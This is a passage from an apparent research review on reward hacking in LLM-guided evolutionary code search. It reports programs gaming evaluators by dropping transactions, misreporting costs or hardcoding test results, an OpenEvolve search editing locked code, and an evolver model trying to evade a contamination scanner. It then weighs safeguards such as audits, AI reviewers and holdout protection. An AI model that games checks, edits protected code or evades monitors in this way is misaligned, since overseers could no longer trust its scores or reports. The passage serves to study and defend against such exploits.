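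One task is to schedule database transactions. As in the job-dropping example, the evaluator doesn't detect missing ones. It supplies three workloads of 100 transactions and calculates the score as 1,000,000/(1 + finish time). AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each workload, which gave a finish time of 46 and a score of 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload and scheduled the other two in full. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions.

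For the audit, Oved and colleagues re-ran each program that would have become the best of its run and rejected any that left out transactions. In three runs, every program at the top of the archive was an exploit, so they dropped those runs. The table combines the audit with counts from their companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, which appears to use the same runs. An advantage of 1.04 means the method's best score was 4% higher than the baseline's for the same number of tokens.

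| Method | Search rules | Runs won by an exploit | Advantage before audit | Advantage after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | Adaptive | 2 of 40 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | Fixed | 1 of 40 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | Adaptive | 0 of 40 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The figure for OpenEvolve is an inference: there were three exploit runs in total, of which two came from AdaEvolve and none from EvoX.

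AdaEvolve's exploits were much more extreme than OpenEvolve's, but the counts are little evidence that adaptive search produces exploits more often. The two adaptive methods together had 2 exploit runs in 80, the same 2.5% rate as OpenEvolve. The counts are also too small to rank the methods. Two exploit runs in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%, and none in 40 with a rate of up to about 9%.

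#### When the exploits appeared

The companion paper gives some indirect evidence about timing. Oved and colleagues calculated the expected best score for different numbers of runs and iterations. For AdaEvolve, this score was already at its maximum with 38 runs of 40 iterations each, so both exploit runs had probably reached the top score by iteration 40. If only one had, a random choice of 38 of the 40 runs would miss it 5% of the time, and the expected score would be noticeably lower.

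OpenEvolve's expected score peaked with all 40 runs at iteration 159, so its highest-scoring exploit probably appeared around then, though a milder version might have appeared earlier. So AdaEvolve seems to have reached its exploits sooner, but this comparison is based on three runs, and EvoX found no exploit in any of its 40 runs.

Operator credit also seems unlikely to have led AdaEvolve to its first exploit. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the search based on past score improvements. Before the first exploit, those improvements all came from programs that scheduled everything, or from smaller omissions that nobody has reported. The controller might still have helped by encouraging bolder edits when legitimate progress stalled.

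#### How one exploit filled an archive

After the first exploit, the controller would register an enormous improvement and give more iterations to the group that produced it. *EvoRank* describes a setup in which AdaEvolve's groups also exchange their best programs from time to time, so an exploit can spread from one group to the others.

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, although their code differed. More than a third of all candidates in that run reached the exploit's score. We would expect this if most edits leave the exploit intact. Once a program schedules only three transactions, changing the rest of its scheduling logic may not affect the result, so the offspring counts as a new program with the same top score.

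*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search nearly meaningless. The 69 programs should therefore count as one discovery and many copies. Oved and colleagues do not report which method produced this run, so we can't tell from it whether adaptive rules make copying worse.

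#### The other four tasks

A different exploit appeared on Cloudcast, where programs plan how to send data between cloud regions cheaply. The simulator calculated the cost from connection data that the program submitted, instead of from the real network, so a program could deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. One such program had the highest score of any EvoX run. When Oved and colleagues removed it, EvoX's advantage over the baseline fell from 1.08 to 1.05. Each adaptive method therefore had a winning exploit on one task that the other did not have.

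PRISM, a task about assigning language models to graphics processors, had the most invalid winners. In 22 of 120 runs, the program with the best score served only 2% of requests. Such programs would have won under all three methods if Oved and colleagues had not filtered them out. The paper does not report how many of the 22 runs used each method. Those counts would be more informative than the transaction results because they cover seven times as many cases.

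The two mathematical tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, produced no exploits in 240 runs. Their evaluators check the submitted arrangement directly. The exploit rate varied much more between tasks (0% to 18%) than between methods on transaction scheduling (0% to 5%).

The choice of language model may also matter. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction schedulers they could check scheduled every transaction. If the true exploit rate were still 2.5%, the chance of finding no exploits would be only about 5%. On Cloudcast, however, three winners misreported their costs.

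Search with fixed rules can also find more than one loophole on the same task. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two exploits that OpenEvolve found while evolving rules for what a language model should keep in its limited memory. In the first, a program returned a list of items to keep, and the evaluator did not check whether the list had the permitted length. In the second, at iteration 1,264, the search changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve did not enforce the lock or mention it in its standard prompt.

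### Public and private scores in EvoTrace

Held-out tests are another way to compare the methods. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 search runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. Some of the runs used ALE-Bench, a set of problems from programming contests on the site AtCoder. The search receives scores on public test cases, but the contest ranks programs on private ones. For 30 runs, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether the program with the best public score also had a better private score than the starting program.

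The runs came from OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. GEPA has a language model write down lessons from earlier attempts and uses them to guide later edits, so all the systems except OpenEvolve adapt in some way.

| System | Runs scored | Both scores improved | Private score fell | Private score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve (fixed) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
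| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The private score fell in 38% of EvoX's runs, 33% of OpenEvolve's and 33% of ShinkaEvolve's. By these figures, three of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, though the paper's text says two did. The three adaptive systems together had a rate of 6 in 21, or 29%, slightly below OpenEvolve's.

EvoX's main problem in these runs seems to be that its changes barely affected the private tests, not that they made programs much worse. It looks worst in the table because it never improved both scores, but its three losses were only 1, 3 and 45 rating points. OpenEvolve had one loss of 1,995 points and ShinkaEvolve had one of 1,610, though both also had gains of more than 1,600.

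The adaptive systems also differ more from each other than from the fixed one, OpenEvolve. Both scores improved in none of EvoX's runs, 44% of OpenEvolve's and two thirds of ShinkaEvolve's, so whether a system adapts is a poor guide to these results. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. On a problem about planning a cleaning robot's route, for example, private scores fell for every system except ShinkaEvolve.

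These counts are uncertain. A more detailed table in the same paper lists 35 results rather than 30, and some systems have no result for certain problems. Each system was also run only once per problem, so luck could account for many of the differences.

Pelleriti and colleagues report that, in a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code an edit added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This happened in all four systems. A later edit might therefore restore an exploit that an ordinary edit had removed, even when the search rules have learned nothing about it.

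### EvoX's own private scores

Liu and colleagues, who developed EvoX, got a much better result on the ten problems of ALE-Bench-Lite, the same subset that EvoTrace uses. They started every system from the same existing programs, by an agent called ALE-Agent, and reported average private scores:

| System | Average private score | Gain over the starting programs |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Agent (start) | 1,874.8 | |
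| OpenEvolve | 1,902.9 | 28.1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,914.6 | 39.8 |
| EvoX | 1,958.2 | 83.4 |

EvoX gained about three times as much as OpenEvolve on tests that did not guide the search. This is evidence that adaptation can find real improvements faster. This result is hard to reconcile with EvoTrace, where none of EvoX's eight runs improved on the private tests.

The studies used different models, which may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 for this benchmark, while Pelleriti and colleagues used five other models, mainly DeepSeek Reasoner. An average over ten problems can also depend heavily on one of them. EvoX's average gain of 83.4 points amounts to 834 points across all ten, while a single OpenEvolve run in EvoTrace gained 1,735. Liu and colleagues describe notable improvements on two problems and smaller gains on some others.

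Even if we accept the result, it does not show that EvoX games its evaluator less, because a system could have both the highest private score and the largest gap between public and private gains. Liu and colleagues do not report the public gains alongside these averages, so we can't calculate that gap.

### CMA-ES against random search

In a November 2026 study, Metoyer compared an older kind of adaptive operator with a search that did not adapt. Each candidate was a set of 12 numbers defining a bonus reward for an agent in a small grid world. The bonus could encourage the agent to look around, pick up and drop objects, or open doors. Metoyer scored each candidate by training agents with the bonus on two tasks and measuring their average success rate during training.

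CMA-ES adjusted where it looked for new candidates as scores came in, while random search drew all its candidates from the same range. Both methods tried 120 candidates, with three training runs per task for each. Metoyer then tested the top three from each method with ten new training runs per task:

| Method | Score during search | Score in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
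| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

CMA-ES looked clearly better on the search scores, but five of the six new scores were close together, and random search had the top three. CMA-ES may have produced many similar candidates in a good region, so that luck strongly influenced which of them scored highest. This would explain why its scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer notes that the new runs used different random seeds, which may have favored some candidates. None of the candidates had exploited a loophole, so the fall measures luck rather than gaming.

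The final tests also give some reason to doubt that the larger fall makes CMA-ES less trustworthy. Metoyer tested the best candidate from each method on a harder task not used in the search. With the CMA-ES reward, the average success rate was 0.457, and 4 of 20 agents solved the task. With the random-search reward, the rate was 0.298 and no agent solved it. The two rewards did not clearly differ on the two original tasks.

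Metoyer then gave agents trained with the CMA-ES reward an action that instantly satisfied their artificial needs, which let them collect the bonus without making progress on the task. Their average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Metoyer ran this test only on the CMA-ES reward, so we can't tell whether the random-search reward would have done better. The action was also absent during both searches, so the test shows that the selected reward had a loophole, but not that the search selected for it. Metoyer adds that one reward from each method isn't enough to rank the methods in general.

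### SpecBench's three search strategies

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026, compares search strategies on long programming tasks and measures the gap between visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check combinations of the same features. A coding agent writes the programs, and an outer search strategy decides which program it should work on next:

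- AIDE builds a tree of programs and usually continues from the one with the highest visible score.
- Linear keeps improving a single program and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line of improvements, but it keeps the version with the highest visible score.

As *SpecBench* describes them, all three strategies follow fixed rules. None changes how it makes edits in response to past gains, so the comparison does not test adaptive operators, but it does show how much the gap can vary without adaptation. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three strategies. With Codex, it was largest under Autoresearch. With OpenCode, it was largest under AIDE, the strategy that gave Codex its best hidden-test results. Overall, the choice of strategy mattered less than the model's capability.

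The clearest exploit came from an AIDE run in which Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version was a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler, only a 2,900-line table of results that Codex had obtained by running the test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because of its higher visible score.

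Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not share the necessary information. A failure this serious can result from unfinished work, without any flaw in how the evaluator calculates the score. A strategy with a larger gap may therefore produce more incomplete programs without finding more loopholes.

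### Counting overfitting as gaming

Changing the definition of gaming can even reverse the ranking of the systems. An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier study by the same researchers that also used ALE-Bench. It counted a run as reward hacking if the public score rose but the private score did not. By this measure, 46.8% of its ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking, although the researchers describe the behavior in those runs as overfitting to the public test cases.

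We can apply the same rule to the EvoTrace counts, if we assume that the public score rose in every run scored:

| System | Private score fell | Private score failed to rise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve (fixed) | 33% | 56% |
| EvoX | 38% | 100% |
| GEPA | 14% | 86% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 33% | 33% |

GEPA has the lowest rate under the first definition and the second highest under the second. The three adaptive systems together have a rate of 29% under the first definition, slightly below OpenEvolve's, and 76% under the second, well above OpenEvolve's. Neither column counts exploits in the sense used here, because an exploit could raise both scores.

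The earlier study also shows why a widening gap in an adaptive system is weak evidence on its own. In 43 of its tasks, an agent had to speed up programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The agent used the same tree-search procedure throughout, so a longer search was enough to widen the gap.

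### Unequal budgets and rare exploits

Differences in token use affect some of these comparisons more than others. On transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues measured about 32,500 tokens per candidate for AdaEvolve and 32,900 for OpenEvolve, so AdaEvolve's more extreme exploit did not come from a larger budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX used about 35,900 tokens per candidate and OpenEvolve 24,900. EvoX therefore used 44% more tokens over the same 200 iterations, which might have contributed to its exploit. With Gemini on PRISM, AdaEvolve used 3.9 times as many tokens per candidate as OpenEvolve.

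In the main runs with GPT-5 mini, the adaptive methods had only a small lead in legitimate progress. Averaged over the five tasks after the audit, EvoX beat independent sampling by 8%, AdaEvolve by 7% and OpenEvolve by 6% at equal token budgets. The runs don't show a large difference in exploit rates. Such a difference would have been hard to explain by faster progress alone, because the lead was so small.

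Most studies have far too few runs to detect an exploit. Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with a fixed version that kept its starting rules, which is a better control than OpenEvolve, and ran each version three times per task. On transaction scheduling with GPT-5, the best scores were 4,348 for EvoX and 4,149 for the fixed version, so neither used an exploit like AdaEvolve's. But if 2.5% to 5% of runs produce an exploit, three runs have only a 7% to 14% chance of including one.

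Even 40 runs per method are too few to reliably distinguish an exploit rate of 5% from one of 2.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 900 runs of each method, or nearly 6 billion tokens per method at the token usage seen on transaction scheduling. Detecting the same proportional difference would take far fewer runs on a task such as PRISM, where invalid programs won 18% of runs.

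Replaying saved runs could take even less compute. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but the median replay reached 76% of the original program's score. Researchers could do the same with the prompts that came just before an exploit. They could use the original and the adapted search rules to build one prompt each from the same saved population, generate many programs from both prompts and count the exploits. With the same population, any difference would come from the changes to the search rules.

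## Which safeguards still work when the operator keeps adapting?

When designers find an exploit, they can delete the program that uses it and patch the evaluator. With a fixed operator, deleting the program and its descendants returns the search to roughly where it was before the exploit appeared. But an adaptive operator keeps the credit it received for producing the exploit, even after they delete the program.

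### Withdrawing the credit

In the two-type model, suppose the first exploit has raised the share of exploit attempts, q, from 1% to 50%. The loophole is still open, but an audit catches and deletes every new exploit. The table shows the next 46,000 proposals if the loop updates the operator after every 1,000:

| What the designers do | q at the end | New exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete exploits only | 91% | About 170 |
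| Also give exploits zero credit from now on | 1% | About 34 |
| Also restore a saved operator with q at 1% | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

If exploits keep their credit, the operator continues learning to produce them even though none survives. Giving them zero credit reverses this, but only gradually, because the share of honest edits has to recover. These figures are inferences from the model, and none of the studies discussed here compares the three responses directly.

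In the closest available experiment, Beigi and colleagues replaced flawed tests with complete ones that didn't reward exploits. The model nearly stopped using exploits, but a direct probe found no measurable drop in how far it had internalized the flawed score. That fits its quick return to cheating when the flawed tests came back. In another version, they closed two of the three loopholes, and after 60 steps the model exploited the third in 49% to 61% of its answers. Withdrawing credit for exploits therefore seems to work only while it covers every loophole the operator can reach.

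Patches can also miss the underlying flaw. Liu and colleagues extended SocioHack from 10 to 100 iterations on five rule systems. The best scores leveled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept rising. Many patches targeted the wording of a plan, and later plans complied with the patches while using the same trick.

Some developers already withhold credit for code that passes tests by gaming them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which a second model inspects code that has passed the tests. Any submission it judges to be a hack earns zero reward.

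A full cleanup would have to include the operator's memory. *EvoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves successful edits as "memory cards" and inserts relevant ones into the prompts of later runs. A card based on an exploit could remain after the whole population is gone. The cards record where they came from, so designers could find and delete those from runs with known exploits.

### Why a hidden test wears out

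A held-out test is no longer an independent check once the loop uses its results to pick programs or operators, even if no program ever sees the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit the resulting overfitting by tracking how much information about the test its results reveal.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 randomly drawn workloads, and a program passes or fails each one. If the search chose the program without using the test, the chance that the test overstates its true pass rate by 10 percentage points or more is at most

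exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.1²) = exp(−20)

or about 2 in a billion. Now suppose the search asks the test yes/no questions, such as whether one candidate beats another. After k answers there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and each could lead to a different final program. The chance that the final score is this misleading is then at most 2ᵏ × exp(−20):

| Yes/no answers used | Upper bound on the chance |
|---|---|
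| 0 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 2 in a million |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 29 or more | No guarantee |

This is a worst case, and most searches will do better. It also covers only overfitting and luck, because an exploit can pass a hidden test that has the same flaw, no matter how rarely the search uses that test.

One remedy is to release less information. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's results on the training data and the hidden data. If the results are close, the method only confirms that they are. Otherwise, it returns a number with noise deliberately added.

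In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar method for machine-learning competitions. It reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. With a 5-point margin, this can happen only about 20 times, however many entries the contestant submits. They also tested a version that sets its own margin. In that test, an attacker submitted random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels and combined the luckiest ones into a single entry, which was no better than chance on new labels. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the entry's accuracy, while the Ladder overstated it only slightly.

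The formal guarantee needs far more hidden tests than this experiment suggests. For 1,000 submissions and a 5-point margin, the theorem requires roughly 70,000 to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the reported best score is within 10 points of the true score. The margin also hides small genuine improvements.

Another remedy is to keep collecting new data. The agent in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) chooses its method of analysis before a new batch arrives, draws its conclusions from that batch, and only then uses the same data to score new candidates. A scheduling team could likewise judge its operator on this week's workloads before letting the search use them.

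### How memory leaks the hidden test

An operator's memory can carry answers from one run into the next. Suppose a loop runs twice and uses 15 answers from the hidden test each time. If everything restarts between runs, the bound for each run is about 0.007%. If the population restarts but the operator keeps its memory, the second run's winner can depend on all 30 answers, and the guarantee no longer holds. Keeping the memory short helps little, since four letters are enough to encode 15 yes/no answers. Dwork and colleagues did not test this application of the theorem to operators.

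Sharing memory between parallel groups should cause a similar problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs hidden examples in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. By analogy, a search with five groups that each get their own feedback might need a hidden test five times as large.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that gaming can occur even when the prompt reveals little. Three language models tried to speed up GPU programs. The loop kept any program that ran faster on the measured settings, then tested the final one on a hidden setting. Of the 53 final programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 did not carry their gains over to the hidden one. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings but only 0.90 times as fast on the hidden setting, because it had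 a special path for the measured case. An audit attributed two of the 16 failures to hardware limits that left no room for improvement, rather than to gaming or overfitting.

Three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and four winning programs passed because they contained special code for it. Gallego repeated these searches with the disclosure removed, and all four cases disappeared. In one search, the winner's speed on the hidden setting dropped from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting program's. The models and instructions stayed fixed in each search, but an outer loop with access to hidden results could write the same kind of hint into its own prompt.

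### Checks in working systems

Vesper, the search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second AI agent read every scored program. Programs the second agent flags as exploits cannot become parents. The tests used circle packing, with two runs per setting and the same number of tokens in each. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

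| Model | Database | Programs written, without → with check | Best valid score, without → with check | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 → 338 | 2.63599 → 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 742 → 568 | 2.63599 → 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 → 101 | 2.63586 → 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 90 → 87 | 2.63598 → 2.61232 | 0% |

Without the check, the stronger model's runs produced impossible scores above 10 billion, but they also produced valid arrangements at least as good as the ones found with the check. The researchers identified these by discarding every score above 3. On this task, that rule worked as well as an AI reviewer and cost almost nothing. A reviewer should be more useful when exploits have plausible scores.

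The share of flagged programs was about twice as high when agents could consult the database. This may be because memory spreads exploits, but two runs are too few to tell. Flagged programs never enter the database, so only undetected exploits or near misses could have spread through it.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the operator from the final test more strictly. It measures how well a model, called the evolver, can improve the code around another model that stays fixed. The evolver can study 160 validation tasks, including the expected answers. The fixed model works in a separate workspace with a read-only copy of the code and no answers. The held-out test uses another 448 tasks, starts only after the evolver has finished, and returns no results to it.

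A scanner also checks the material the fixed model retrieves for benchmark answers, and any task with a confirmed match scores zero. An AI audit of the full records then looks for attempts to hide such material. Of nine evolvers, only MiniMax M3 tried to evade the scanner. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero and recalculated MiniMax M3's result. Because the audit covered complete runs, the change corrected the published score but probably came too late to affect what the evolver had learned during the search.

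Among three lower-ranking evolvers, Kimi K2.7 Code had the highest final validation score (45.9) but the lowest score on the held-out tasks (38.7). Unlike the other two, it had gone back to its highest-scoring version. Part of that version's high score may have been luck, since scores for identical code could differ by 2.2 points between evaluations.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users but reports no measured effects. It recommends validating winning programs on held-out data after the experiment and putting the scoring code in a file the model can't see. Other checks reject programs that use forbidden functions, alter protected code, give different outputs for the same input or finish suspiciously fast.

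The job-dropping scheduler could pass all of these checks, including the held-out one if the new workloads use the same evaluator. Google Cloud also suggests raising the penalty when a search produces solutions that violate a constraint. But a penalty of 5 points per missing job would still leave this program with 25 points, far above the legitimate maximum of 6.67. Rejecting incomplete schedules outright is safer, and Google Cloud recommends stating this rule in the problem description if larger penalties fail.

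### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, evolves its evaluators alongside the agents they judge. It works in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents' work.
2. The search also develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with labels from people or objective tests.
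3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it has a higher anchor score after an allowance for uncertainty. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right counts as 0.53, and one that gets 80 of 100 right counts as about 0.73.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every record that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates each agent's standing.

Erasing these records is a form of credit withdrawal, because they help decide which agents write successors. It keeps the programs, unlike deleting an exploit, which leaves the operator unchanged. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents barely changed after the evaluator was replaced. However, an exploit that fools both the old and new evaluators would earn its credit again.

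On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. That is a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, the rates were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

The gains were larger for writing scientific papers, where there is no objective score. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer came from the same system as the best evolved writer, but the other three also preferred that writer's papers. In a separate test, a reviewer that never changed eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, which suggests that the writer had learned to satisfy that reviewer. None of these experiments counted exploits.

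#### Can the anchor be gamed?

The anchor is a fixed test that the search uses repeatedly, so the search can overfit to it as it can to any other hidden test. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak, noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift. They keep separate examples for a final check, which can reveal overfitting to the anchor but not labeling errors that affect both sets.

An evaluator with a higher anchor score also might not be better at judging what the search produces. On DeepSWE, the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that judged patches alongside the benchmark's own tests. Almost every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed those tests. The last one accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The search had produced its best coding agent before it started using this reviewer, so the reviewers' judgments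 probably contributed little to the two-task lead. Developing coders and reviewers together may have helped in another way, since most edits changed code that both used.

To make reviewers harder to fool, Iacob and colleagues also rewarded them for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates, but it was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. This method treats every AI paper in the pool as one to reject, so it could penalize good work.

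### What the safeguards cost

Restricting what agents can reach seems to be the safeguard that reduces task success the least. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the test environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant change in task success (83.2% and 82.8%). But the experiment did not test an operator that kept adapting to the hardened environment, which might find new exploits. In Harmony Harness, protecting the scoring files did not prevent every exploit once the search could read the grader's error messages.

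Reviewing every candidate takes more tokens. With Vesper's check, the stronger model got about a quarter fewer programs from the same number of tokens. With the weaker model, the check found no exploits, and the best scores were lower. The Red Queen Gödel Machine used 37% more tokens than the fixed-evaluator search to reach its best DeepSWE agent, but fewer on Polyglot.

Restoring an earlier operator can erase what it has since learned about making honest edits. When q is 50%, half the proposals in the two-type model are exploit attempts, so returning q to 1% would nearly double honest gains if nothing else changed. But if the operator had meanwhile raised the success rate of its honest edits from 10% to 20%, restoring the earlier version would undo that improvement and almost exactly cancel the gain. A mistaken flag does similar harm, because it teaches the operator to avoid a useful kind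 of edit.

Designers could save money by auditing only the candidates about to earn operator credit. With q at 1%, they would audit about 100 of every 1,000 proposals. They could save more by auditing only gains above 10 points, but near misses worth 2 points would go unchecked and could still teach the operator to attempt exploits.
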